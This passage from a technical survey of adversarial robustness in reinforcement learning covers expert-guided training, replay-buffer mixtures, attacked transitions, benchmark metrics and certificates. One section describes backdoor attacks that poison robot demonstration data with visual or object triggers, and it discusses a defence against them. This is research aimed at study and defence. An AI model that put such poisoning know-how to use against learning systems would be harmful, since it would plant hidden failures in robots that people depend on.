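| PPO, left turn | 54.7 | 53.5 | 61.5 | 63.7 |
| SAC, left turn | 72.3 | 78.5 | 76.8 | 81.2 |
| TD3, left turn | 39.2 | 79.8 | 78.2 | 80.5 |
| PPO, merging | 82.5 | 76.2 | 70.3 | 82.5 |
| SAC, merging | 69.8 | 68.2 | 69.8 | 70.3 |
| TD3, merging | 65.5 | 59.7 | 54.2 | 56.0 |

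The expert helped with left turns but not with merging. This fits its own performance against the PPO car, where it caused collisions in 51% of left turns but only 16% of merges. When the PPO car was merging, a fixed penalty made the attacker worse, and the decreasing penalty only brought it back to the level it reached without an expert. Against the TD3 car, even the decreasing penalty left the attacker 9.5 points worse. The attacker may have got stuck like the delivery robot, since the rule keeps the penalty's weight high for as long as the attacker does badly.

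### Blind spots and unfamiliar states

A student can inherit its teacher's mistakes. RS-DQN uses the teacher's highest-rated action as the training label, even when that action is wrong. If KataGo taught a student this way, the student would learn KataGo's losing moves in ring positions. Robust training would then make it keep choosing those moves even when an attacker altered its input.

A KL penalty can also preserve an expert's blind spot. If the expert in the delivery example never took the 10-point route, the penalty would be infinite for any policy that did. The robot could not use the best route until the penalty's weight was exactly zero.

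Expert data also contain few of the situations an adversary creates, because a competent policy tends to avoid them. A student that makes a mistake on 1% of steps has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 steps. One mistake may lead to a state the expert never visited, where the student is more likely to make another. Researchers can let the student act and record what the expert would do in the states the student reaches, but the expert may not perform well in those states either.

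Fan and colleagues reduce this problem by combining five expert networks and relaxing the guidance where they disagree. If two networks recommended accelerations of −2 and 2, each with a variance of 1, the combined recommendation would have a mean of 0 and a variance of 5. The learner could then try a wide range of actions with little penalty. Combining networks doesn't help when they all make the same mistake, which is quite possible because they learned from the same data.

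### Tampered demonstrations

Someone who can edit an expert's demonstrations can plant a weakness in the agent that learns from them. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) describes such an attack on behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy recorded actions. The attacker links a visual pattern, the trigger, to a particular action, then adds it to the agent's camera image after training to make the agent take that action. The attack leaves the recorded actions unchanged, so checking them wouldn't reveal it.

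The trigger can also be a real object. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026), the attacker puts an object in a part of the workspace that doesn't matter for the task and changes only the part of the demonstrated motion that makes the robot fail. A robot that learned this association could pass every test without the object.

An attacker may need to change very few demonstrations. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) describes an attack that replaces only five of the 500 used to train a robot policy. Training the policy to resist small pixel changes would not necessarily help, because an object on a table can change many pixels by much more than such training usually allows for.

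*Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* also proposes a defence that works while the robot is operating. The defence uses trusted demonstrations to identify the parts of the image that matter for the task. If the policy's attention falls on a suspicious region elsewhere, the defence cleans those pixels before the policy chooses an action. The method requires some demonstrations that the attacker has not altered, and it could miss a trigger placed on an object the robot needs for its task.

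### Missing comparisons

To test whether an expert makes an agent more robust, researchers would need to train the agent with and without the expert, then train new attackers against both versions. A brief search found no 2026 paper that does this. Andam and colleagues trained separate attackers for every agent they tested, but they compared robustness penalties, not experts.

Such a comparison should also include simpler ways to give the agent a good start. Schott and colleagues, for example, began adversarial training with an agent that could already run well, without using a separate expert.

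## What should the replay buffer contain?

An off-policy agent can learn from an expert throughout training if its replay buffer holds the expert's transitions alongside its own. The buffer may also hold episodes in which an adversary interfered. The designer must decide which transitions to keep and how often to sample each kind.

### Why the mixture matters

The critic learns only from the transitions in its training batches. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ROAD*, describe each round of training as a search for the Q-values that minimise

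$$\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big]^2$$

Here $d(s,a)$ is how often the batches contain action $a$ in state $s$, and $Q_{\text{old}}$ is the critic from the previous round. If the batches never contain a transition, its weight is zero and nothing corrects the critic's estimate for it.

The size of the weight matters too, because a network can't estimate every value exactly. Suppose it gives two similar situations the same estimate, although one is worth 10 and the other 0. The best single estimate is the average of the two values, weighted by how often each situation appears. This average is 0.1 if the valuable situation makes up 1% of the batches, and 5 if it makes up half.

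If a buffer holds 10,000 expert transitions and 990,000 of the agent's own, uniform sampling draws an average of only 1% of each batch from the expert transitions. Half-and-half sampling raises this to 50%. The table assumes batches of 256.

| | Uniform | Half-and-half |
|---|---|---|
| Expert transitions per batch | 2.6 | 128 |
| Draws of each expert transition in a million batches | 256 | 12,800 |
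| Draws of each of the agent's own transitions | 256 | 129 |

With half-and-half sampling, the algorithm draws each expert transition 99 times as often as each of the agent's own. The critic trains far more on the expert's play, but it may memorise those few transitions, and it trains just as often on any errors they contain.

### Keeping demonstrations permanently

An early method, DQfD, never deletes the expert's data. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, had a person play each of 42 Atari games between three and twelve times, then trained an agent as follows:

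1. Put the person's transitions in the buffer and train the network on them for 750,000 batches.
2. Let the agent play, and add its transitions to the buffer. When the buffer is full, overwrite the agent's oldest transitions but none of the person's.
3. Draw each batch from the whole buffer, giving transition $i$ the probability

$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{0.4}}{\sum_k p_k^{0.4}}, \qquad p_i = |\delta_i| + \epsilon_i$$

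The prediction error $\delta_i$ raises the priority of transitions that the critic predicts poorly. The bonus $\epsilon_i$ is 1 for a demonstration and 0.001 for the agent's own play. If the critic predicts a demonstration and one of the agent's own transitions perfectly, the demonstration is sampled about 16 times as often. If both errors are 1, the ratio is only 1.3. The share of demonstrations therefore changes with the errors during training. In the hardest games, such as *Pitfall*, it rose over time.

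DQfD also needs a loss that favours the person's action $a_E$:

$$\max_a\big[Q(s,a) + l(a_E,a)\big] - Q(s,a_E)$$

The margin $l$ is 0.8 for every action except $a_E$, where it is 0. If the person's action has a Q-value of 5 and the best alternative has 4.5, the loss is 0.3. The critic has no data on actions the person never tried, so without this term Q-learning could spread a high but arbitrary estimate for one of them to earlier states.

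Over the first million steps, DQfD outscored a comparable agent without demonstrations in 41 of the 42 games. The other agent needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD beat the demonstrator's best score in 14 games. Storing the demonstrations permanently wasn't enough by itself. In the two games where Hester and colleagues tested alternatives, a method that kept and mixed in the demonstrations without the extra loss and one that only started with a buffer full of them both did much worse than DQfD.

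### Half old data, half new

Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, found a simpler recipe, RLPD, which has no pre-training and no imitation loss:

1. Put the prior data in one buffer and start an empty one for the agent's own transitions.
2. Let the agent act, and store the result in its own buffer.
3. Draw half of a batch from each buffer.
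4. Update a group of critics, typically ten, towards a target computed from one or two of them picked at random.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, usually several times, then update the policy and let the agent act again.

Half-and-half sampling alone often failed, because the critic's estimates for untried actions could grow without limit. RLPD prevents this with layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the critic so that no Q-value can exceed the size of the final layer's weights. On three simulated robot-hand tasks, RLPD beat earlier methods using only 22 human demonstrations, but it made no progress on any of the tasks without layer normalisation.

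Across 30 tasks, RLPD matched or beat earlier methods, in one case by a factor of 2.5. The exact share of old data mattered little. Lowering it to 25% slightly raised the final return on one walking task, but made learning slower and less consistent where rewards were rare. Starting a single buffer with a large amount of mediocre data helped at first but later held the agent back, probably because the batches contained too few of its own recent transitions.

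The recipe spread quickly. *SERL* (2024), a software suite for robot learning, uses RLPD as its core algorithm. *Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) criticizes RLPD for sampling at random within each half, without regard to how useful a transition is to the current policy.

### Shares that change during training

*The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that if a single buffer starts with the old data, the mixture of old and new changes automatically as the agent adds new data. If the buffer starts with 10,000 expert transitions, they make up half of it after 10,000 steps, 10% after 90,000 and 1% after 990,000. Designers can also change the mixture on a schedule. According to Yang and colleagues, the 2018 robot-grasping system QT-Opt raised the share of new data from 1% to 50%.

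Yang and colleagues compared such rules on 24 simulated tasks, including maze navigation, running and kitchen work. All the agents first trained on a fixed dataset, then continued training by interacting with the environment. The table shows average normalised scores.

| Share of old data | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 54.1 |
| 10% | 62.2 |
| 20% | 57.3 |
| 30% | 58.7 |
| 40% | 56.5 |
| 50% | 56.3 |
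| Falling from 50% to 10% | 59.0 |
| Old data closest to the current policy preferred | 61.8 |
| Chosen during training (ROAD) | 72.0 |

Every fixed share in the table was the best fixed choice on at least one task. Someone who knew the best fixed share for each task in advance would average 66.4, still below ROAD's average.

ROAD tries shares between 10% and 50%, and gives each a score:

$$R = \Delta_{\text{off}} - \kappa\,\Delta_{\text{on}}$$

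$\Delta_{\text{off}}$ is how much higher the critic rates the current policy's actions than the recorded ones in states from the old data. $\Delta_{\text{on}}$ is the same difference in states from the new data, where a large value early in training may mean that the critic overestimates values. ROAD mostly uses the shares with the best recent scores but keeps testing the others. It performed best on 21 of 24 tasks. But Yang and colleagues did only four training runs per task, and some results varied widely. The scores for the shares also rely on the critic being fairly accurate on the old data, which is doubtful if those data are sparse or someone has tampered with them.

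Another approach selects individual episodes. *Adaptive Replay Buffer for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures how likely the current policy would be to take the recorded actions, averages this over each episode, and samples more often from episodes with higher averages. Averaging stops a few unusual transitions from dominating the batches.

### Faster learning and worst-case return

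The experiments with DQfD, RLPD and ROAD measured how quickly agents learned or how much return they earned without an attack. None trained an attacker against the finished agents. They are good evidence that mixing old and new data speeds up learning, but no evidence that it raises worst-case return.

Faster learning could help indirectly, by leaving more of the training budget for practice against adversaries. But a larger share of expert data leaves less room in each batch for the unusual states that adversaries create.

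### How many attacked transitions?

Adversarial training puts a different kind of data in the buffer, and the share of this data affects which conditions the agent prepares for. The delivery robot in the earlier example can take route A, which earns 10 on a normal day and nothing on a disturbed one, or route B, which earns 7 on a normal day and 6 on a disturbed one. If half of the days in the buffer are disturbed, the robot learns to take B. In a city where only one day in ten is disturbed, it then earns an average of 2.1 less per day than it would on A. If one day in ten is disturbed in the buffer but half are in the city, the robot learns to take A and earns an average of 1.5 less per day than it would on B.

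In *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) trained DQN agents to play Breakout and Pong, then continued training while altering each observation with a fixed probability, using FGSM with a budget of 0.004. When they altered 20% or 40% of observations, the scores fell and then recovered, but at 80% or 100% the agents didn't recover before the experiment ended.

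Behzadan and Munir suggest that recovery begins once the buffer holds a "critical mass" of attacked transitions, enough for random batches to represent the attack. This would explain why the scores fell before they rose, but Behzadan and Munir didn't measure the buffer's contents at the turning point. Their explanation also can't account for the failures at 80% and 100%, where attacked transitions accumulated fastest.

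Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Analysis and Improvement of Adversarial Training in DQN Agents With Adversarially-Guided Exploration*, offer an explanation for those failures. When the buffer records a false observation as the true state, it pairs that observation with a reward and next state that came from a different state. These records bias the critic's estimates, and correct records have to outweigh them. They derive a limit of 50% attacked observations, assuming uniform sampling and an attacker who always succeeds in changing the action.

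Their experiments on balancing a pole are consistent with this limit but don't show exactly where it lies, since they also tested only rates of 20%, 40%, 80% and 100%. At the two higher rates, the agents did fairly well at first because the buffer still held normal transitions. This advantage disappeared after about 50,000 steps, when new data had overwritten the entire buffer. Attacked transitions would disappear in the same way if the attacks stopped, so an agent that practises against an attack only once may forget its defence.

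When not under attack, the recovered agents in Behzadan and Munir's study played almost as well as the originals, and they played better than the originals when FGSM altered every observation. But they had trained on this same attack, so their worst-case returns could be much lower. *Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020) reports a similar trade-off for attacks on actions. Adversarial training nearly halved the number of times the attacker reached its goals, but slightly lowered the agent's performance without an attack.

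The right share of adversarial data probably varies between tasks and algorithms. In Go, for example, KataGo learned its defences from training data in which only 18% of games were against the adversary.

### Attacking every step

Training on nothing but attacked episodes can also work. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, started with trained agents and retrained them as follows:

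1. Find the action with the lowest Q-value in the true state.
2. Compute the direction in which to change the observation to make this action more likely.
3. Try several random distances in that direction, and keep the false observation that leads to the worst action.
4. Let the agent act on it, then update the agent with the result.

This is the version for a DQN. For agents with continuous actions, the attack follows the gradient of the critic instead.

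The retrained agents had higher returns than ordinary agents over a wide range of masses, lengths and other physical properties in four simulated tasks. Both groups trained for the same number of steps, so extra practice doesn't explain the difference. But Pattanaik and colleagues tested the retrained agents on changed physics, not on new attacks, so the results don't show how they would perform against an adversary.

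Differences in the tasks, attacks and algorithms may explain why this succeeded when Behzadan and Munir's agents failed to recover at 100%, but what the buffer records may also matter. If it stores the true state, an attacked step is an accurate record of a bad action, and an off-policy agent can learn from it without harm. If it stores the false observation, the critic learns the biased values that Behzadan and Hsu describe. Pattanaik and colleagues' published algorithm doesn't specify which it stores.

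An agent can also practise bad actions without false observations. In Behzadan and Hsu's adversarially guided exploration, the agent tries actions with low Q-values more often, since an attacker would try to trigger them. A new attacker trained against the resulting pole-balancing agent did less damage than one trained against an ordinary agent. This is direct evidence about an adaptive attack, but it comes from one simple task, and the attacker was still improving when its training ended.

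### When the records are wrong

A faulty sensor, a careless annotator or an attacker can corrupt the transitions stored in the buffer, even if the agent sees and acts correctly. Sampling the corrupted transitions often magnifies the problem. If 100 of the 10,000 expert transitions in the earlier example are corrupted, they make up 0.01% of the buffer but 0.5% of each half-and-half batch. Prioritizing transitions by prediction error could make this worse, because a false reward may keep producing a large error however well the critic learns the task.

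*Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that learn from corrupted data in both offline and online training. They found that corruption makes an agent assign small probabilities to many bad actions. This does little harm when the agent always takes its most likely action, but it wastes time when the agent explores. In a small maze, the typical route grew from 18.4 steps to 27.6.

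Their method, RPEX, builds on policy expansion, which freezes the policy learned from the old data and trains a second one beside it. Both policies propose an action. RPEX gives proposal $a_i$ from policy $\pi_i$ the weight

$$\exp\!\big(Q(s,a_i)/\alpha\big) + \kappa\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a_i)-V(s)}{\pi_i(a_i|s)},\,-10{,}000,\,100\right)$$

and chooses between the proposals in proportion to their weights. The first term is ordinary policy expansion, and the second penalises actions that are both bad and unlikely. If an action's Q-value is 1 below the value of the state, the fraction is −2 when the policy picks that action half the time and −100 when it picks it 1% of the time. In the corrupted maze, He and colleagues found that this correction shortened the typical route to 20.4 steps.

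They then tested RPEX on three simulated robots, with noise in 30% of the old data and in half of the new episodes. The starting agents had learned with RIQL, an offline method that limits the influence of very large prediction errors. Each figure below averages the normalised scores of the three robots.

| Corrupted records | Before further training | RIQL | Policy expansion | RPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
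| Observations | 43.4 | 22.5 | 30.8 | 42.0 |
| Actions | 68.4 | 64.8 | 90.9 | 103.1 |
| Rewards | 66.1 | 69.8 | 83.0 | 91.6 |
| Next states | 55.5 | 62.3 | 61.7 | 63.9 |

RPEX had the highest average for every kind of corruption. With corrupted observations, it prevented most, but not all, of the damage from further training, so an agent that stopped learning would have done slightly better. Training more often on each batch of experience helps RLPD learn quickly, but in these tests it slightly lowered performance overall and helped mainly when the recorded actions were wrong.

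He and colleagues ran the final tests in a clean environment. The results therefore show that an agent can learn well from bad data, but not that it can resist an attacker after training. An RPEX agent might still fail if someone altered its observations.

### Which past adversaries to keep

An agent that trains against a series of adversaries has to remember its defences against the early ones. A simple buffer keeps data from the early adversaries only if it is large enough. If the buffer holds a million transitions and each adversary produces 250,000, the fifth adversary's data replaces all the data from the first. The nine rounds of Go training avoided this because games from every round happened to stay in the training data.

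Keeping equal amounts of data from every adversary is safer but leaves few transitions from each one in a batch. If attacked transitions make up 20% of a batch of 256 and the buffer covers 100 adversaries, each adversary contributes about one transition every two batches. The designer could favour adversaries that still beat the agent, as league training does, and keep a small minimum amount of data from the rest in case the agent forgets how to handle them.

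Replay rules that favour data close to the current policy could cause the critic to stop assigning low value to a trap. Once an agent has learned to avoid the trap, it no longer takes the actions that led there, so episodes containing the trap would match its policy poorly and rarely appear in the batches.

Saving the adversaries themselves avoids part of the problem, because they can play against the current agent and produce up-to-date transitions, which on-policy methods such as PPO need anyway. Running the adversaries again takes more computation than reusing stored transitions, and it is only possible if the adversary is a program the designer can rerun.

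A brief search found no experiment comparing these rules, so the choice is based on reasoning and a few training runs designed to answer other questions.

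## How far can benchmark results be trusted?

A robustness score is usually an agent's average return under the strongest attack that the testers tried. Apart from sampling error, this can't be lower than the true worst-case return:

$$\min_{\nu\,\in\,\text{allowed attacks}} J(\pi,\nu) \;\le\; \min_{\nu\,\in\,\text{attacks tried}} J(\pi,\nu)$$

The robustness score is the lowest return $J(\pi,\nu)$ that policy $\pi$ gets under any attack $\nu$ tried, so another attack can lower the score but never raise it. This holds even for Andam and colleagues' tests, which used 2,328 attackers per agent. Retrained adversaries have beaten Go programs that had seemed safe.

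### How a score falls as attacks improve

When Sun and colleagues introduced the PA-AD attack in 2021, they tested it on agents with the best defences then available. One agent, which controlled a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, had been trained with both ATLA and SA-Reg's penalty. It kept 70% of its return under SA-RL, previously the strongest attack, but only 4% under PA-AD with the same perturbation budget.

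In *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (2023), Zheng, Ma and colleagues later attacked what appears to be the same agent. Their attack, IMAP, needs no access to the victim's network. It gives the attacker a bonus for exploring, for example by luring the victim into risky states, so that the attacker doesn't settle on the first weakness it finds.

| Attack | Needs the victim's network | Agent's return |
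|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5,359 |
| Random noise | No | 5,366 |
| Robust Sarsa | Yes | 4,136 |
| SA-RL, Sun and colleagues' test | No | 3,765 |
| SA-RL, Zheng and colleagues' test | No | 3,125 |
| IMAP, best of four versions | No | 2,611 |
| PA-AD | Yes | 220 |

The two SA-RL results are not strictly comparable because Zheng and colleagues rewarded the attacker differently. In their test, IMAP lowered the return by a further 514 points. The much larger drop under PA-AD depends partly on access to the network, so it matters most to a designer who can't keep the network secret.

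Papers can also exaggerate a new attack's advantage over earlier ones. Zheng and colleagues state that IMAP lowers the performance of WocaR-RL agents by 34–54%, but they measure the drop from the return without an attack. On Hopper, the earlier SA-RL attack cut the return from 3,616 to 1,850, and IMAP cut it to 1,646.

An attack's strength also depends on how the attacker trains. Nakanishi and colleagues tested robustly trained PPO agents against SA-RL attackers that used different learning algorithms. On Walker2d, the agent scored 4,101 against an attacker trained with PPO but only 293 against one trained with SAC. On Hopper, the PPO attacker was stronger, and the agent scored 1,528 against it and 3,686 against the SAC attacker.

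Older attacks sometimes lower an agent's score the most. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* reports that a WocaR-RL agent scored 2,124 under PA-AD and 1,452 under SA-RL, but 1,171 under the older Robust Sarsa attack.

Averaging over attacks can hide a failure. In Sun and colleagues' results, the Ant agent averaged 3,745 across attacks and random noise but scored 220 under PA-AD. On Walker, the SA-Reg agent had a higher average than the ATLA agent (3,259 against 3,178) but a lower minimum (1,042 against 1,224).

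A defence can also work against random noise but not against an attack. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, adversarial training reduced a simulated car's safety cost under random perturbations from 48 to between 0.1 and 15. Under the paper's new attack, the same defended agents had a safety cost of 65–72.

### Defences that filter observations

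Some defences clean up each observation before the policy receives it, which is attractive because the policy needs no retraining. In *RoAd-RL* (June 2026), Mohan, Kriegl and Schön present a library for testing these defences. They trained DQN, PPO and SAC agents on LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and Highway, a driving simulation. They combined these six agents with four attack settings (none, FGSM, PGD and JSMA, which changes only the most influential readings) and eight defence settings, including no defence, for a total of 192 configurations. They tested each configuration for 600 episodes across five perturbation budgets from 0 to 0.05.

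The table shows some of the results. A score of 1 means the agent did as well as it did with no attack and no defence, and a negative score means its average return was below zero.

| Agent and attack | No defence | Smoothing | Random noise | Rounding | Outlier clipping | Attack detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander DQN, FGSM | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.55 | −0.45 | −2.02 |
| LunarLander SAC, PGD | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.35 | −0.85 | −0.63 |
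| Highway DQN, FGSM | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Highway SAC, PGD | 1.00 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

In LunarLander, outlier clipping and the attack detector did far more harm than the attacks. The detector replaces a suspicious observation with the last one it classified as clean. A falling spacecraft's readings change constantly, so the detector probably flagged normal motion as an attack and left the agent acting on old information. The DQN agent's score with the detector was almost the same under all three attacks, which also suggests that the detector caused the damage.

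Temporal smoothing, which averages the last three observations, was the most successful defence in LunarLander, but it nearly halved the SAC agent's score on Highway, where the attacks had done no harm. Mohan and colleagues still describe its performance as consistently strong.

The PPO results provide little information about robustness. The LunarLander agent was so weak that small perturbations often improved its score. The Highway agent scored 1.000 in every reported combination, perhaps because its actions hardly depended on what it observed.

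The attacks were not adapted to the defences. The attack code receives the current observation and the policy, but not the defence, so it looks for a perturbation that would fool the policy if nothing filtered it. Smoothing changes the effect of that perturbation to

$$\bar\delta_t = \frac{\delta_t + \delta_{t-1} + \delta_{t-2}}{3}$$

If an attacker changes a reading by 0.05, −0.05 and 0.05 on successive steps, the average change is only 0.017. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can add 0.05 every time, which makes the average change 0.05. The improvement from 0.59 to 0.75 therefore shows that smoothing helps against an attacker who ignores it, but an adaptive attack might remove much of the benefit. An attacker who knew about the harmful defences could do at least as much damage, so those defences would still be harmful.

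Rounding can also be part of training. *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (Luu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) replaces each reading with the nearest of a small set of learned values and trains the agent on the result. Suppose the values are 0.2 apart and an attacker can change a reading by at most 0.05. A reading of 0.23 still becomes 0.2, so the attack has no effect. But the attacker can push a reading of 0.29 over the boundary at 0.3, and the agent then receives 0.4 instead of 0.2, a change four times the attacker's limit.

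Luu and colleagues point out that rounding also blocks the gradients many attacks use. This alone is weak protection, because SA-RL and IMAP don't need those gradients. A fair test would train such an attacker against the agent and its filter together.

### Wider test suites

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 60 tasks, including walking, handling objects and cooperation between agents. A tester can disturb the agent's observations, rewards or actions, or the environment itself. The disturbance can be random noise, an attack, a change to the robot's body or an outside event such as wind, occurring at every step or occasionally. In one example, a language model receives the task description, current state and reward, and generates a false state for the agent. This lowered a PPO agent's return on the Ant task more than random noise from a similar range did.

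Gu and colleagues found weaknesses in every group of algorithms they tested. PPO's return on HalfCheetah fell quickly as noise increased, especially if the agent hadn't trained with noise. OMPO, a method designed for changing dynamics, did much worse when gravity and wind varied. However, most of these tests also applied the disturbance during training, so they show how well an algorithm learns under disturbance rather than how well a trained agent handles a disturbance that wasn't in its training.

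*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) is the largest comparison so far. It tested 17 robust algorithms and 6 standard ones under 273 kinds and strengths of disturbance. In the main comparison, the robust algorithms led by an average of 10.3 points under the mildest changes, on a scale where 0 and 100 are reference scores for each task. Under the strongest changes, the lead fell to 5.1 points. For the walking robots, the mildest changes altered gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10%, and the strongest by 40%.

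Part of this lead comes from the algorithms that the robust methods build on. One group of methods that learn from a fixed dataset and generate extra experience with a learned model beat the average standard algorithm by 9.8 points, but beat the same base algorithm without the robust additions by only 2.5 points, with a 95% interval that included zero. Two groups of methods that learn by interaction gained more, at 5.5 and 6.6 points. But ATLA, in the first of these two groups, trained for about 5 million steps and standard PPO for 2 million, so some of that group's gain may come from longer training.

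The disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did best. ATLA with SA-Reg's penalty was designed to defend against altered observations, but it also led the tests with altered actions. Combined disturbances were much harder, and under them the two strongest algorithms both fell below half of their undisturbed scores.

These results are more informative about ordinary changes than about attackers. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the attacks on observations use gradients to change the agent's next action, and none is trained to plan ahead. The suites also leave out some kinds of agents. *ARB4WM (2026)*, a benchmark for agents that learn a model of their environment, notes that most earlier work doesn't explain which part of such a model causes a failure.

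### How the metric can change the ranking

A tester has to reduce thousands of episodes to a few numbers. The area under the curve averages the return over all perturbation budgets up to a maximum:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{\epsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\epsilon_{\max}} J(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon$$

Mohan and colleagues divide this by the agent's score without an attack or defence. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst episodes, such as the worst quarter. The interquartile mean averages only the middle half of the results. Andam and colleagues applied it to episodes, but it is more useful for comparing training runs, because one very lucky or unlucky run can't dominate the result.

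Suppose two agents each play eight episodes under the strongest attack. Agent A's returns are 0, 20, 80, 90, 90, 100, 100 and 100. Agent B's are 60, 60, 65, 65, 75, 75, 80 and 80.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average return, no attack | 100 | 80 |
| Average return, half budget | 90 | 75 |
| Average return, full budget | 72.5 | 70 |
| Area under the curve | 88 | 75 |
| Area divided by return without attack | 0.88 | 0.94 |
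| Interquartile mean, full budget | 90 | 70 |
| CVaR of the worst quarter, full budget | 10 | 60 |

A leads on average return, area and interquartile mean. B leads on CVaR, and also on area when we divide it by each agent's return without an attack. B leads on this second measure because it loses a smaller share of its return under attack, even though A earns more on average at every budget. For a robot that must not fall, B is the better choice because its worst episodes are much better.

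Return may also omit something the designer cares about. In Chen and colleagues' test with a robot arm, two agents had the same 99.6% success rate at opening a drawer. The agent trained with domain randomization exceeded the limit on joint strain in every episode, while the agent trained with a penalty for uncertain safety outcomes stayed within it in 84% of episodes.

### Guarantees from certificates

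A certificate is a proof that the return can't fall below a certain level under any attack the threat model allows. It therefore gives a lower bound on the worst-case return, while tests with attacks give an upper bound.

Randomized smoothing provides such proofs by adding random noise to every observation before the policy acts. Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and an attacker shifts an observation by a total distance of $\epsilon$. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the agent receives nearly the same range of noisy observations as before, so its behaviour can't change much on average. The total variation distance between the two distributions is at most

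$$D_{\text{TV}} \le 2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma}\right) - 1$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the attacker shifts only the first observation, the average return can fall by at most $D_{\text{TV}}$ times the difference between the highest and lowest possible returns.

| Attack size relative to noise, $\epsilon/\sigma$ | Largest possible loss, as a share of the return range |
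|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 1 | 38% |
| 2 | 68% |
| 4 | 95% |

More noise gives a stronger guarantee but makes the task harder. The random-noise defence in *RoAd-RL* used a standard deviation of only 0.01, while the attacker could change readings by up to 0.05 at every step, so noise that small would guarantee almost nothing.

In September 2026, Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extended these guarantees to a measure that penalises variable returns:

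$$U = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta G}\big], \qquad \beta < 0$$

For small $\beta$, this is roughly the average return plus $\beta/2$ times the variance of the return. With $\beta = -0.6$, an agent that always earns 1 scores 1, while an agent that earns 0 or 2 with equal probability scores 0.72.

The certificate is the lowest score possible under any distribution of episodes close enough to the one without an attack. A real attacker may be unable to produce some of these distributions, so the bound can be too pessimistic. It can still be tighter than the simple formula above because it uses the agent's actual returns. Li and colleagues estimate these returns from sampled episodes and allow for sampling error, so the bound holds with 99% confidence.

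In LunarLander, pole balancing, and a machine-repair problem, agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified scores than ordinary agents, especially at large budgets. In the repair problem, they repaired the machine earlier, so a small error in its observed condition was less likely to change the decision. But too much caution lowered the certified score. In LunarLander, the score rose as the training value of $\beta$ went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8.

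The guarantees depend on strong assumptions. Li and colleagues' proof covers an attacker who alters only the first observation. They argue that this captures long-term effects because an early change influences everything that follows. They cite a 2021 result that converts attacks spread over an episode into attacks on its first step, but they don't prove the corresponding result for their own risk-sensitive measure.

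The attack budget also covers the whole episode, whereas most benchmarks set a new limit at every step. If an attacker changes all eight LunarLander readings by 0.05 for 200 steps, the Euclidean distance over the episode is 2. This is 40 times the noise of 0.05 that Li and colleagues used, and twice their largest budget. At a budget of 0.2, the simple formula already allows a loss of 95% of the return range.

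Li and colleagues didn't attack the agents they certified, so the gap between certified returns and returns under attack is unknown. If an agent had a certified average return of 40 and scored 70 under the strongest known attack, its true worst case could be anywhere between the two, a range that a better attack or a tighter proof might narrow.

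## Do learned value estimates survive a move to a new setting?

A value estimate predicts the return of one policy in one environment, so it can become wrong when either changes, even if nobody attacks the agent.

When an agent trained on a fixed dataset starts acting live in the same world, the true values of its policy stay the same, and live interaction exposes errors that were already in its estimates. If the dynamics change, however, an estimate that was exactly right can become wrong. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that is ten steps away is worth about 3.5. If the floor becomes slippery and the trip takes twenty steps, the same reward is worth only 1.2. A new opponent can also make a correct estimate wrong, because its moves help determine what happens next.

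Most of the evidence concerns the move from a dataset to live interaction. The findings on how errors spread should also apply to other changes of setting. The remedies transfer less well, because most depend on the old policy or data still being a good guide.

### How one wrong estimate spreads

Suppose an agent has learned from a dataset that action A is worth 10 in a certain state. Action B leads to a state that never appears in the data. Training has never corrected the critic's estimate for that state, which happens to be 20. When the agent first tries B, it receives no immediate reward, so Q-learning moves the value of B towards

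$$0 + 0.9 \times 20 = 18$$

B now looks better than A, so the agent switches to it. The error also spreads to earlier states. A state one step earlier was worth 9 when the agent planned to take A, but now appears to be worth 16.2.

The agent can correct the error only by visiting the unfamiliar state. Suppose that state is actually worth nothing, each visit removes a tenth of the error, and the estimated value of B is updated to match. The agent then needs six visits before it rates A above B again. Its return is lower throughout this period, even though the environment has not changed.

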